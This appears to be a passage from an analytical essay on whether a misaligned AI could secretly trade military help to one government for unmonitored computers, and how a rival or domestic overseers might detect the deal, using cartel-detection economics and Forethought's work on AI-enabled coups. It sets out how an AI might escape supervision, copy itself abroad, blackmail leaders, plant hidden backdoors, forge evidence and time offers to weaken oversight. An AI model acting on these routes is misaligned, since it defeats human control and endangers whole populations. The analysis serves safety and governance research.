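Suppose the AI delivers first and A wins. A faces an expected loss of 0.1 of the prize from having freed the AI, and could avoid some of it by cutting power to the AI. Unless A needs more help, it has little reason to keep its promise. The leaders who made the promise may also lose office, and a secret agreement does not bind successors who don't know about it.

According to the taxonomy of barriers to trade, people would probably take property back from an AI more readily than from one another. Many doubt that an AI has interests that matter. Seizing an AI's assets gives other people little reason to fear for their own property, and few expect that it would lose them much future trade.

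A could cheat more subtly by handing over the computers but continuing to watch them. The AI can measure how fast its programs run, but it would struggle to prove that nobody is reading its memory. A would then get the AI's help while keeping much of its protection. The AI might anticipate this and ask for something A can't take back, such as permission to copy itself to machines abroad. That would remove most of the AI's reasons to distrust A, along with A's main safeguard, the ability to shut the AI down.

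The central difficulty in the bargain is that whatever protects one party exposes the other. When people trade with each other, a court can often protect both at once.

### Tests and traps

A's leaders also have to work out who is making the offer. Their own security service might be testing whether officials would break the cap. B might have gained access to the system and be trying to catch A cheating or feed A false plans. People could pose as an AI, the reverse of a case Patel imagined in which an AI poses as a criminal gang to rent a server farm.

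If B has set a trap, accepting leaves A with a 0.3 chance of winning, the same as if B had discovered a real deal. With a 20% chance of detection, accepting a genuine offer gives A a 0.68 chance of winning. A should therefore refuse if it thinks the chance of a trap is above 47%. An official below the top may be more cautious, because failing a loyalty test would end his career even if it didn't harm his country.

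The AI would have similar trouble trusting a deal, since developers can test models in invented situations and train them on invented facts. Redwood thinks negotiating is riskier for the AI than for people, because people may learn something from the conversation, while the AI forgets it by default. A side offer comes close to a confession of misalignment, so the AI would want to be sure it was talking to A's real leaders.

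The taxonomy describes how an AI might reason about this. If everything it believes is false, nothing it does will help, so it can ignore that possibility. It can then ask whether faking the evidence it has seen would have taken more resources than honouring the deal. An AI that does AI research should be able to judge this fairly well. A message from someone claiming to be A's defence minister is easy to fake, whereas months of detailed supply records from A's army are not. An AI that already plans A's operations is therefore better placed than most to judge whether the evidence is real. But according to the taxonomy, AIs will probably remain too easy to deceive if research into planting false beliefs in them continues as it has.

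### How distrust raises the price

The taxonomy treats a deal's feasibility as roughly the product of four quantities: each side's gain from trade and each side's credibility. No deal is possible if any of them is zero, but a large gain can partly make up for low credibility.

The case of A and the AI shows why multiplying is reasonable. Let c be the probability, in A's view, that the AI will deliver, and h the probability, in the AI's view, that A will pay. Ignore detection, and suppose that the AI helps only A. A's expected gain is then 0.4c − k. An AI that expects to receive only half of what A promises will ask for twice as much autonomy. If the danger rises in proportion, k becomes 0.1/h, and A gains by accepting only if

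c × h > 0.25.

A secret deal between the AI and faction A is possible only if their estimates of each other's reliability, multiplied together, come to at least 0.25. If each thinks the other 60% reliable, the product is 0.36 and the deal is possible, but at 40% the product is 0.16, which is too low. The risk of detection raises the requirement. Even if the AI trusts A completely, a 20% chance that faction B finds out in time means A must think the AI at least 44% reliable, up from 25%.

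The proportional rise in k is only an assumption, and the danger may grow faster. Raising the offer also won't always overcome distrust. Redwood observes that people may be less credible if they promise an AI an implausibly large reward, and the same applies to an AI that offers A a quick victory in exchange for a few servers.

### Help that A can check

Shulman's solution to distrust was for the AI to offer help whose value A can check on delivery, without having to trust the AI. The table gives some hypothetical examples.

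| Help | What A can check on delivery | What A must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The key to B's military cipher | Whether it decrypts B's messages | That B doesn't know, and isn't sending false messages |
| A flaw in B's air-defence software | Whether an attack works on a captured copy | That the AI won't tell B how to repair it |
| A missile design | Whether prototypes fly and hit their targets | That the design has no hidden defect |
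| A plan for a campaign | Whether A's officers find it sensible | That it will work, and that B hasn't seen it |

A test can show whether a product works, but it's much worse at showing that the product has no hidden features. In the interview with Shulman, Patel recalled that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had revealed that he could give himself secret access to Unix machines. An AI might similarly supply a missile that passes every test but contains a fault that only the AI knows how to trigger.

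None of these checks can show that the AI is helping only A. A genuine cipher key can become worthless within a week if the AI warns B. A is best protected when the help settles the contest within days, because the AI then has little time to trade B a countermeasure, and B may have nothing to offer once A has won. The AI has much longer to change sides if it gives A designs that take a year to build.

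By asking to escape supervision, the AI also gives A verifiable evidence of its misalignment without getting anything in return. Redwood and the taxonomy both describe such evidence as one of the easier things to get from an AI through a deal, because people can often check it straight away. A could then refuse the deal and tighten its controls on the AI. A cautious AI might therefore begin with hints that it could later pass off as a misunderstanding.

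### Delivery in instalments

A and the AI could also limit their losses by trading in small steps. If the AI delivers its help in ten parts, each raising A's chance of winning by 0.04, and A relaxes its supervision by a tenth each time, neither side loses much if the other stops. Redwood's escrow scheme for open deals similarly has people release part of the payment as they confirm part of the AI's compliance. A and the AI would struggle to find an escrow agent they both trusted to keep the secret, so each would have to rely on the other wanting the next part.

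The wish to keep trading disappears at the last exchange. Whoever receives the last part has no reason to give anything in return, so the other side won't deliver it. If both sides can foresee this, the next-to-last exchange fails for the same reason, and so on back to the first. An open-ended series of exchanges avoids this problem, but A may stop needing help once it wins.

Autonomy is also harder to hand over in small steps than help is. A few unwatched hours may be enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere, in which case the first tenth of the concession is worth almost as much to it as the whole. Goldstein cites work by James Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can often reach agreements when power shifts gradually, which favours small steps. But Goldstein also expects AI capabilities to improve in sudden jumps, and A would not see a jump on computers it had stopped monitoring.

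Spreading the exchange in instalments over a year instead of a few weeks protects A from the AI, but it also gives B longer to discover the deal.

### Mutual exposure

If neither side trusts the other's promises, each might rely on its ability to expose the other. The AI could threaten to send B proof that A had broken the cap, and A could threaten to tell the AI's developers that it was misaligned. A related idea appears in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a repost of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's critique of the *AI 2027* scenario. The researcher Lukas Finnveden suggested that AIs planning a joint takeover would try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power afterwards, instead of depending on promises. Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that people could try to do the same in their deals with AIs.

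The threat of exposing each other gives A and the AI more reason to keep quiet at the start than to keep their promises at the end. Before the AI's help is decisive, exposure would cut A's chance of winning to 0.3. After A has won, B can do little about the deal, so the AI's threat is much weaker just when A is most tempted to cut the power. A's threat also weakens with time, because the developers can't easily shut down an AI that has copied itself elsewhere.

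B might not believe the AI, since B knows that an AI can invent records. A's leaders could also claim that the AI took the computers without permission. Details B can check, such as the building's address, would make the AI's story more convincing.

But the AI could also use the threat of exposure for blackmail. Once A has made even a small concession, the AI can demand a larger one in return for silence. A could then be worse off than when it first considered the offer, because refusing no longer restores its position under the cap. A's leaders should consider this before agreeing to even a harmless-looking trial exchange.

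### Would a government accept?

Given so many reasons for distrust, Patel's doubt that any government would accept seems reasonable. Shulman replied that one might hope so, but that an AI would have many arguments. It could ask why it should obey officials it had no part in choosing, or say that it wasn't hostile to humanity and that treating its partners well afterwards would require little sacrifice, which Shulman thought not totally unbelievable. He also supposed that it could gather secrets about individual leaders, threaten their lives, and negotiate far better than any human politician. An AI still under supervision might be able to do much less.

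Patel then gave an example that supports Shulman. For decades, Lyndon Johnson convinced shrewd conservative politicians from the American South that he was on their side. They promoted and funded him, and as president he did the opposite of what they expected. Johnson had years of personal contact to win their trust, which an AI making a sudden offer would lack, but his backers also had those years to detect his deception. The example makes it believable that experienced leaders could misjudge an ally, though it is little evidence of how often they would.

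The discussion after Kokotajlo's post was about a different choice, whether misaligned AIs would side with each other or with people. Davidson asked why they wouldn't join some human group, since a single AI that did so could inform on the rest. He argued that people can make more credible promises because they can use legal institutions they are committed to upholding, whereas AIs plotting to seize power would be relying on partners who were already lying and breaking the law. Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, and put the chance below 50% even if the offer would prevent a takeover. Davidson answered that a few people could make a deal without everyone's agreement, and that some AIs might be satisfied with much less.

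By dealing in secret, A gives up the legal institutions that Davidson saw as a human advantage. But Finnveden also thought that private individuals would struggle to give an AI lasting bargaining power without a government's support, and A is a government. Davidson's point about numbers applies especially strongly here, because a secret deal may need the consent of only a handful of ministers.

Others in the discussion disagreed about whether any deal could be genuine. GideonF suggested that a misaligned AI might prefer to help humanity defeat two rival AIs in return for 80% of future resources, rather than split everything three ways with them. Thane Ruthenis replied that people can't make a real deal with a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, because they can neither enforce it nor verify it. If they asked the AI for tools to check its compliance, it would supply tools that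 didn't work. This is a strong argument about a superintelligence, but it applies less to an AI that A can still monitor and shut down. After the AI has run on unmonitored computers for some time, however, A may not know which kind it is dealing with.

The mutualism paper raises a separate worry, that A could lose even if the AI kept its word. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, competition drives each group's return down to what it would get if bargaining broke down. That can be less than the group had before the AI existed. A and B are close to identical as suppliers of unmonitored computers. The paper notes that suppliers can keep their leverage if they control the input jointly, which is roughly what the cap allows A and B to do. If A accepts the deal, it might gain an advantage over B while helping to destroy the leverage both have over the AI.

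The paper's conclusions depend on its assumption that AIs become more independent of people as they become more capable. Those conclusions also concern lasting relationships, whereas A may need the AI to keep its word for only a year. A bargain that is bound to fail eventually can still be worth making if A can end it first. A's leaders would have to be confident that they could, and the AI would have a strong incentive to encourage that confidence.

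All of this assumes that A's leaders know they are bargaining. Goldstein expects many people to keep seeing AIs as docile tools even after they have become agents, and so to overlook the possibility of bargaining with them. A minister who thinks this way might dismiss a side offer as a malfunction. He might also approve what looks like a technical request for a faster server with less logging, in return for better plans, without asking whether the AI could be trusted. The AI would then get its computers without having to make a credible promise, though the next administrator could turn the logging back on.

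## How the rival could find out

Suppose A accepts the offer and the AI keeps its word. B can't read A's logs or sit in on its cabinet meetings, so it has to judge whether there is a deal by watching what A builds, buys and wins. Members of a price cartel have a similar problem. Each knows its own orders and perhaps the market price, but not what a rival privately charged a customer.

### A discount for one customer

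Some cartels inspect their members' accounts, but Stigler thought this gave only limited assurance and that nothing could replace learning from buyers what they had paid. When buyers won't say, the basic sign of cheating is that a seller is getting business it would not otherwise get. The equivalent sign for B is that A succeeds at something it shouldn't have been able to do with the help the cap allows.

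Secret discounts are hard to hide when many customers receive them. If a rival has a probability p of hearing about any one discount, its chance of hearing about at least one of n discounts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, a seller who gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63.4% chance of exposure. With 1,000 customers, exposure is practically certain. Stigler therefore expected cartels to keep their prices up for small buyers even while members secretly undercut each other for the largest ones.

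The AI makes its side offer only to A, so n is 1 and the chance of exposure is p, or 1% in Stigler's example, which makes this the hardest case to detect. A doesn't have to change how it treats anyone else, and B has no large group of customers to question.

The rival faction, B, is more likely to find out about the deal if more people know about it. If 30 ministers, engineers and guards know, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling B within a year, B has a 45% chance of hearing about it. With five people, who may be enough to switch off the monitoring, the chance is just under 10%. Delivering in instalments also makes exposure more likely. If each of ten exchanges carries a 5% risk of exposure, the total risk is 40%.

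The AI itself might also tell B. Stigler observed that buyers often reveal a secret discount so that other sellers will match it, though they learn to keep quiet if each disclosure ends the discount. Similarly, an AI that also wants autonomy from B might reveal its deal with A to get B to match it, but it has reason to keep quiet if disclosure would end the deal.

Stigler thought a cartel could detect secret price cuts most easily when selling to governments, because officials open sealed bids in public and announce each bidder's price. He thought cuts were among the hardest to detect in construction, where each office building is a separate project, often for a new customer. Without open bidding, the losers can't tell whether the winner undercut them. A war between A and B would be more like an office building project than a regular government order.

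### Telling a cheat from bad luck

Even where sales are frequent, a seller who loses customers may just be unlucky. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (Carlton and Peltzman, 2010) illustrates this with six sellers and 60 buyers, who each choose a seller every week by rolling a die. A seller averages ten sales a week, but by chance alone it makes fewer than eight in about one week out of five. If a cheat takes one of its sales every week, the total shortfall takes about 33 weeks to reach twice the normal random variation in the seller's total sales. If the cheat takes five a week, it takes two weeks.

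Stigler calculated how much a cheat could gain before a rival became suspicious. In his model, a seller infers cheating when it loses unusually many old customers and one rival picks up unusually many of them. He set the limit for each number at one standard deviation above the average, and both would exceed their limits by chance about 10% of the time. With two sellers, a cheat can increase its sales by the following amounts without exceeding the limits.

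| Number of buyers | 95% of buyers normally stay with their seller | 70% normally stay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| 400 | 1.5% | 3.2% |

The amount a cheating seller can gain undetected falls roughly with the square root of the number of buyers, because luck averages out over many sales. It rises when customers often switch sellers for innocent reasons. Adding sellers hardly changes what a cheat can take from each rival, but it gives the cheat more rivals to take from. With ten sellers, 100 buyers and 90% of buyers normally staying with their seller, a cheat can gain 5.4% from one rival and about 50% from all nine together without being detected. If the nine pool their records, the most it can gain undetected falls to about 29%.

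B has nobody inside the cap to pool records with. It could compare notes with other countries that watch A, but Stigler warned that a member of such a pool may itself be cheating, and one of those countries might have its own arrangement with the AI.

The more the AI's help improves A's chances, the easier it should be for B to notice, provided A uses it repeatedly. Suppose A and B fight frequent border skirmishes, which each side normally wins half the time, and the AI's help raises A's chance of winning each one to 90%. A would then win five in a row 59% of the time, compared with 3% by luck. So A would do better to keep losing half the skirmishes and save the help for the decisive battle. Until that battle was over, B would have no unusual results to make it suspicious, and by then it would be too late.

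### Punishing results when nobody has cheated

A cartel that can't identify cheats can punish everyone whenever results are bad. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that see the market price but not each other's output. A low price might mean that a firm has overproduced or that demand has fallen. The firms agree on a trigger price, and if the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period before colluding again.

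No firm ever cheats by overproducing in this model, and every firm knows it. When the price falls, they can all infer that demand fell, but they start the price war anyway. If they excused a bad month on the grounds that no one had cheated, overproducing would carry no penalty and firms would no longer have a reason to avoid it.

Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices in which honest firms have a 2.5% chance of hitting the trigger in any normal week. When they hit it, they compete for ten weeks. The cartel therefore has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in price wars. These numbers are close to those Porter estimated for American rail freight in the 1880s, so the pattern may occur in real markets, though Green and Porter stress that their model fits only a narrow range of industries.

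This remedy would harm A and B much more than it harms railways, which can raise their rates again after ten weeks of low prices. If A and B respond to a bad result by suspending the cap for ten weeks, the AI goes unsupervised in both countries for that time, and it may have copied itself elsewhere by the time they try to restore the agreement.

Suspending the cap for both sides may not even deter cheating. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, studied firms that can see each other's sales but not each other's prices, as in many cartels that sell to industry. Suppose two firms agree to punish both if either one's market share exceeds 70%. A firm that cuts its price slightly makes its own share more likely to pass 70% and its rival's less likely to. These effects cancel, so cheating this way doesn't make punishment more likely. Harrington and Skrzypacz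 proved that if total demand is fixed, firms using such rules can't sustain a price above the competitive one. A contest over territory is similar because one side's gain is the other's loss.

The same thing happens if A and B agree to suspend the cap whenever the balance of power tips too far in either direction. Suppose random events move the balance with a standard deviation of 1, and A and B suspend the cap if the balance moves by more than 1. Without secret help, the chance of suspension is 31.7%. If secret help shifts the balance towards A by 0.1, the chance is 32.0%. It reaches 52% only if the help shifts the balance by one standard deviation. A neutral rule would thus have some effect on decisive help and almost none on the smaller deals that might come before it.

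Harrington and Skrzypacz found that cartels can solve this by having firms that sell more than their quota, and so appear to have cheated, compensate those that sell less, for example by buying from them. All the firms must accept the sales figures, and the citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' sales. A and B have no agreed measure of military strength to audit, and a side that has just become stronger can more easily refuse to compensate the other.

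### The lysine cartel, and how long cartels last

The cartel in lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, policed itself by tracking members' sales volumes. At a meeting that investigators recorded in March 1994, Terrance Wilson of the American company Archer Daniels Midland told the other producers that his company would keep to the agreed prices if it was sure of selling 67,000 tons that year. Of their prices, he said, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for." In January 1995, his colleague Mark Whitacre reported sales of 68,334 tons, 2% above the target.

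The cartel still had trouble with cheating. *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels* (Bernheim and Madsen, 2014) describes how the cartel's members spent much of 1993 and 1994 discussing why European prices were below target. They first blamed commodity traders and exchange rates, then settled on undercutting by particular members. One producer, Eurolysine, had been signing up big customers at the old price just before announcing a new one. The cartel briefly suspended sales to push prices back up, but there is no record that it punished anyone.

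At the criminal trial of Archer Daniels Midland executives over the lysine cartel, a defence lawyer cited the cheating, saying that the company had stolen customers and undercut competitors, and that the competitors routinely lied to each other. The defendants had a reason to make the cartel sound ineffective. The complaints at the cartel's own meetings are better evidence, since the members weren't making them for a court. They suggest that even people who met regularly and exchanged sales figures could consider innocent explanations for many months before accusing anyone. B would have less information than the cartel members, and perhaps less time.

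Bernheim and Madsen argue that a working cartel can tolerate some cheating. In their model, two firms each have a home market that they can serve more cheaply, but they are too impatient to keep to the monopoly price. The best arrangement of the kind they analyse has a target price and a lower floor. Each firm sometimes raids the other's market at prices between the two, and nobody retaliates. A raiding firm is punished only if its price is at or below the floor, because the cartel needs the whole threat of punishment to deter the worst cheating. In the American Sugar Institute of the 1920s, members caught hiding price cuts as kickbacks would apologise and stop. The Institute would ban the method, and members would invent another.

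Like the sugar producers, A and B could overlook an unread log and end the cap only over something serious. But a sugar producer could at least see how much business it had lost to a rival, while B sees neither the log nor the block of computers.

The record of actual cartels is somewhat encouraging about cheating. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed many studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and a few survived for decades. Cheating ended some of them, but new competitors and disputes over how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed were more common problems.

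Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted a median of seven years and a mean of 8.1. Antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of them, often after a member or a whistleblower came forward. Only six broke up mainly because of cheating, including one in aluminium phosphide that lasted eleven months. Cheating was also constant in many of the others.

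These figures probably understate how often cheating destroys a cartel. Prosecutors are less likely to notice a cartel that collapses within a few weeks, and according to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates put the share of cartels that authorities uncover at between 10% and 33%. A lysine producer can also complain and carry on, because it can usually win back lost customers the following year, whereas B may not get a second chance.

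Cartels that compensated members for lost sales were less likely to break up, while retaliation against cheats was associated with more breakups. Retaliation may not have caused those breakups, since cartels already in trouble have more cheating to retaliate against. Still, the finding gives B little reason to expect that punishing A would restore the cap.

### What B might notice

*Detecting Cartels* (Harrington, 2004) describes two broad ways to detect a cartel. An investigator can find evidence of communication between the firms or notice its effect on the market. B could likewise learn about the AI's dealings with A from somebody who knows, or infer them from A's behaviour. The table gives some hypothetical signs.

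| What B notices | Innocent explanation | A check B could make |
|---|---|---|
| A's forces seem to know B's plans | A has a spy, or B's officers have been careless | Change the codes and see whether A's advantage disappears |
| A tests a missile years earlier than B expected | B's forecast was wrong, or A had foreign help | See whether B's own engineers, using the AI within the cap, can design something similar |
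| A's industrial output jumps | New factories, or a rise in world demand | Compare A with similar economies |
| A data centre uses more power | New public services, or a hot summer | Look for the services, and compare the weather |
| An engineer defects and says nobody is monitoring some of A's machines | He wants money, A sent him, or he misunderstood routine maintenance | Test the details he gives |

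B would have the most trouble ruling out the innocent explanation that A's successes came from help the cap permits. A already uses the AI for military planning and weapons research, so B should expect surprising successes even if A is honest. B can best judge A's successes by comparing them with its own progress using the same AI, although A may have better engineers or have asked better questions.

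B may learn little from changes in computing, because a block of computers draws about the same power whether or not anyone reads its logs. B would have more to detect if the machines had been idle beforehand, or if the AI later asked for more of them.

Defectors can tell B about the deal, but they may come forward late. Levenstein and Suslow describe how the French company Rhône-Poulenc, facing charges over vitamins, confessed to a cartel in methionine that a large outside producer had already made ineffective, but said nothing about one in methylglucamine that was still working well. An official of A who expects his side to win has little reason to defect, and one who is disillusioned with the AI may not reach B until after the AI has become dangerous.

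Harrington distinguishes screening, which picks out suspicious behaviour, from verification, which tries to exclude innocent explanations. He describes a study in which Bajari and Ye examined 138 auctions for road-maintenance contracts in the American Midwest. They estimated what each firm should bid given its distance from the job, its spare capacity and similar factors, then checked whether the unexplained parts of two firms' bids were correlated. Four of the 23 pairs failed the test. The firms in three of those pairs had rarely bid against each other, which left one serious suspect, and another test pointed to a second pair. Those two pairs involved three firms, two of which had earlier paid damages for colluding with the third.

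B would struggle to do as well, because Bajari and Ye had engineers' estimates of what every job should cost, and B has no such estimates for missiles. Harrington also points out that colluding firms could pass both tests by raising all their bids in proportion. A could do something similar by releasing the AI's inventions at a believable pace, though that would delay its victory and give B longer to find out.

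To test for a sudden change in A's behaviour, B's analysts need to get the suspected date from a source other than the data they are testing, such as a defector's account of when the deal began. Harrington warns that investigators who pick the date of a suspected change by looking at a set of prices can't then use those prices to test whether anything changed. Similarly, if B's analysts become suspicious because A tested many missiles in March, comparing tests before and after March will nearly always seem to confirm their suspicion.

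B's analysts may also be using the AI. If they ask it whether A's new missile looks suspicious, they are asking a party to the deal. They could assess the missile without it, but that would take longer, and B doesn't have much time.

### Finding out in time

Carlton and Peltzman emphasise that cheating on a cartel is profitable because of the delay before detection, and B likewise has to discover the deal in time. In the starting case of the earlier calculation, B needs a 50% chance of doing so to make A indifferent. The table shows the monthly chance of discovery this requires, assuming it is the same every month. The last column assumes that B needs two months to respond after discovering the deal, perhaps to convince its own leaders or move its forces.

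| Months until the help is decisive | Monthly chance needed if B can respond at once | Monthly chance needed if B needs two months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 12 | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 10.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 20.6% | 50% |

B needs about a 5.6% chance of discovering the AI's secret help each month to have an even chance of discovering it within a year. That seems within reach of a competent intelligence service. If the help takes only three months, B needs a 20.6% chance each month, and a slow government has only one month in which discovery would be useful.

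Assuming a constant monthly chance of detection makes B's task look easier than it is. A weapon is easiest to hide while it exists only as a design, and becomes visible when A starts to build and test it. If B has no chance of noticing anything for the first nine months of a year, it again needs a 20.6% chance of detection in each of the last three. The AI can also choose to offer help that is harder to detect. A cipher key or a flaw in B's air defences takes less time to use than a missile programme, and there is less for B to see.

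### False alarms

B can improve its chances of detecting a secret deal by treating weaker evidence as proof, but it will then falsely accuse A more often. If B has a 2% chance of a false alarm each month, it has about a 38% chance of at least one in two years, and about 70% in five. Watching more indicators also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of looking suspicious by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

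Suppose B starts a month believing there is a 10% chance that A has a secret deal. Its analysts raise the alarm in 5.6% of months if there is a deal and in 2% if there isn't. After an alarm, B should put the probability of a deal at about 24%, so roughly three out of four such alarms are false.

B might be right to act on an alarm anyway. If there is a deal and B does nothing, its position is worth 0.1 of the prize. If B frees its own AI in time, its position is worth 0.6, which is its 0.7 chance of winning minus 0.1 for the danger from the AI. If there is no deal and B frees its AI, A does the same, and each side ends up with 0.4 instead of 0.5. Acting therefore gains B 0.5 if the alarm is true and loses it 0.1 if the alarm is false, so it is worthwhile whenever B puts the probability of a deal above one in six. At a probability of 24%, B breaks the cap, although A is probably innocent.

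B would be more careful if acting wrongly did more damage. If a mistake would lose it 0.3 of the prize, as a needless war might, B should wait until the probability passes 37.5%. The comparison also leaves out the option of gathering more evidence first. Waiting for evidence is useful if the AI's help would take two years to become decisive, but of very little use if it would take three months, so B would be quicker to act on poor evidence when the AI moves fast.

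Demanding better evidence has a drawback too. If B waits for two independent signs in the same month instead of acting on one, its chance of a false alarm over two years falls from 38% to about 1%. But if a real deal produces each sign with a 5.6% chance a month, independently of the other, B's chance of catching it within a year falls from 50% to under 4%. The signs of a real deal would probably appear together more often than that, because they have a common cause, but B would still miss many deals.

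A's leaders can make the same calculation. If they expect a 38% chance that B will wrongly end the cap, keeping to the cap is worth about 0.46 to them instead of 0.5. The highest risk of detection at which A would accept the AI's offer then rises from 50% to 56%. B's suspicion therefore makes A a little more likely to accept, and if A hasn't accepted, it may find that hard to prove.

The AI gains if the cap collapses, so it has reason to encourage these mistakes. It could send B forged evidence of a deal with A. Or, without lying, it could give A a burst of unusually good help of a kind the cap allows. B would see successes it couldn't explain, and it couldn't tell A's honest denials from those of a cheat. If B then freed its own AI and A did the same, the AI would have unsupervised computers in both countries without having made a side offer to either.

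## Which gaps in oversight leave room for a private offer

Faction B has to infer the deal from outside because everyone who could observe it directly works for faction A. Most plans for supervising AI assume that the staff who read its logs, and their superiors, want to catch a misbehaving system, so the AI would have to evade them. An AI making a secret offer can instead approach the superiors, who may gain more by accepting the deal than by stopping it.

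Suppose an analyst in A's defence ministry reads a conversation in which the AI proposes the bargain. She tells her director, who tells the minister, but the minister has already accepted the offer. The minister restricts the file to four people and moves the analyst to another department, so the AI still gets its computers even though the monitoring detected its offer.

### Noticing a deal and stopping it

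Supervision stops a deal only if somebody notices it and the news reaches a person who will act. Suppose a minister's analysts have a 95% chance of noticing a deal, but their report has only a 5% chance of getting past the minister. The chance that they stop the deal is then just under 5%. A parliamentary committee with worse tools might notice 40% of deals and act on 80% of those, so it would stop 32% of them. Better monitoring software would hardly help the analysts, because they already notice nearly every deal.

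A's leaders may attempt the deal even if A's own overseers are likely to stop it. With a 20% chance that B finds out in time, the deal was worth 0.68 of the prize to A, or 0.18 more than keeping to the cap. If A's overseers cancel the deal before the AI gets its computers, A returns to the 0.5 it would have had under the cap. Leaders who care only about A's position would therefore attempt the deal however good the overseers were.

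They hold back only if getting caught costs them something personally, such as their jobs or their liberty. Let s be the chance that the overseers stop the deal, and f the personal cost to the leaders, measured as a share of the prize. They hold back if

s × f > 0.18(1 − s).

The value of f has to be above 0.38 with the committee's figure of 32%, and above 3.4 with the analysts' figure of 5%. In the second case, the leaders would have to dread dismissal more than three times as much as they want victory.

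A's overseers also have a reason not to tell B about the deal. If B learns of it in time, A's chance of winning falls to 0.3, so a patriotic committee would cancel the deal quietly. That would preserve the cap, but B can't count on A's domestic overseers, even honest ones, to tell it anything.

### Leaders who misuse AI in secret

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is the closest worked-out analysis of this problem. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. It focuses on AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and hacking. Davidson and Finnveden, who argued in the comments on Kokotajlo's post about whether AIs would side with people, did most of the research.

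Forethought describes several ways AI systems would help a plotter. A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that obey only him. He could have systems built with a hidden loyalty to him, which they would pass on to the systems they later helped design. Or he could keep the most capable systems to himself.

The last of these is most relevant to A. Forethought expects companies to restrict access to dangerous capabilities, even for employees. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, saying that it would make him more productive or reduce legal liability, and a head of state could demand it for national security. Employees would find it hard to refuse. A's minister therefore has a respectable excuse for giving the order the AI wants.

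In most of Forethought's scenarios, the AI is loyal to the leader. The AI that approaches A has its own aims, and A's leaders give up control in exchange for what it offers, whereas a plotter would want more control. This difference affects which of Forethought's safeguards would work.

| Safeguard | Against a leader with a loyal AI | Against a side offer |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the model, taken after training | Reveals later tampering with the model | Little use, because A leaves the model alone and just stops watching it |
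| AI that alerts outsiders if somebody asks for help with a coup | Useful unless the AI is secretly loyal to the plotter | Little use, because the AI proposed the deal |
| Outside audit for hidden objectives | May find a secret loyalty | May find the AI's own aims before it makes an offer |
| Several people must approve access without monitoring | The leader needs accomplices | The leader needs accomplices |
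| AI systems from several developers | No single developer can subvert all of them | Another system might report the offer, or make one itself |

Forethought mentions misaligned AI only briefly. A plotter might unknowingly rely on systems that pretended to share his goals, and his coup might succeed until the systems took power themselves. Forethought thinks people would be less likely to use an AI that was obviously misaligned. This supports Patel's doubt that a government would accept, since an AI that asks for its freedom in return makes its misalignment fairly obvious. But A's leaders might knowingly take the risk if they expected B to accept.

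A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought still expects them to help, partly because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and partly because other powerful people would resist losing their access to information. It also thinks many leaders would seize power only if given an easy opportunity. That is less reassuring when the AI supplies the opportunity, but it also suggests that modest obstacles could matter. For example, a minister who needs three signatures and the supplier's consent to switch off the logs can't accept the offer in a private conversation.

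### Reviewers who answer to the leaders

If the minister appoints the reviewers, sets their budget and receives their reports, the AI has to persuade only the minister. The deal would still leave traces in the ministry's files, which might show that somebody changed the monitoring settings, that the weekly reviews of one group of machines then stopped, and that the analyst who asked why has since moved to procurement. These records would give an outsider good questions to ask, though they wouldn't prove a deal.

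To find these traces, a court, a national audit office or a legislative committee would need the right to read settings and staffing records without going through the minister. Forethought wants AI developers to share information about how people use their systems with legislators from all major parties. Opposition members, unlike the minister's own reviewers, gain by exposing a minister's misconduct. But they may also want A to beat B. If the minister briefs the opposition's leaders early and they approve, those leaders become accomplices.

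Forethought wrote its safeguards for democracies. If A has no independent courts or legislature, the closest substitute may be a rival within the government, such as a security service that distrusts the army. That rival would have a motive to look for a secret deal, but it might take over any deal it found.

In a company, the leader is the chief executive and the reviewers are usually his employees. Forethought wants boards that can overrule executives, separate teams in charge of different stages of development, and security that holds against the most senior insiders. The last requirement is unusual because the security would constrain the people paying for it.

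### Secret and wartime work

Outside reviewers often can't see classified work, and states normally classify the kinds of help A most wants from the AI, such as broken codes and weapon designs. The exemption that covers A's permitted work with the AI can therefore also hide the deal. An inspector cleared for one programme may not know that another exists. Classification also reduces the number of people who could tell B about the deal.

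Outside review is easier to suspend in wartime. Forethought expects less scrutiny in a crisis, when commanders may think a badly tested system is less dangerous than the enemy. The AI can choose when to make its offer, and might approach A the week after a defeat, when an emergency order to suspend the logs for 30 days would not seem unusual. Even if the logs resumed on schedule, the AI could have had enough time to copy itself elsewhere, since that may take only a few hours.

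Secret programmes leave a lot of paperwork, including budgets, access lists and the orders that classified them. The most suspicious item would be an exemption that covered the AI's supervision as well as the content of its work. A can keep a missile design secret and still let a cleared inspector confirm that somebody reads the AI's logs. The inspector would need to come from outside the chain of command and have a list of every exempt programme, because he can't ask about programmes he doesn't know about. Forethought similarly accepts that governments shouldn't share military capabilities widely, but wants several government bodies to oversee them.

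### Records in two places

A bought the AI from a developer, and each holds part of the record. The developer may know which version of the model A is running, on how many machines and with which settings. The ministry knows who gave the AI its instructions and why.

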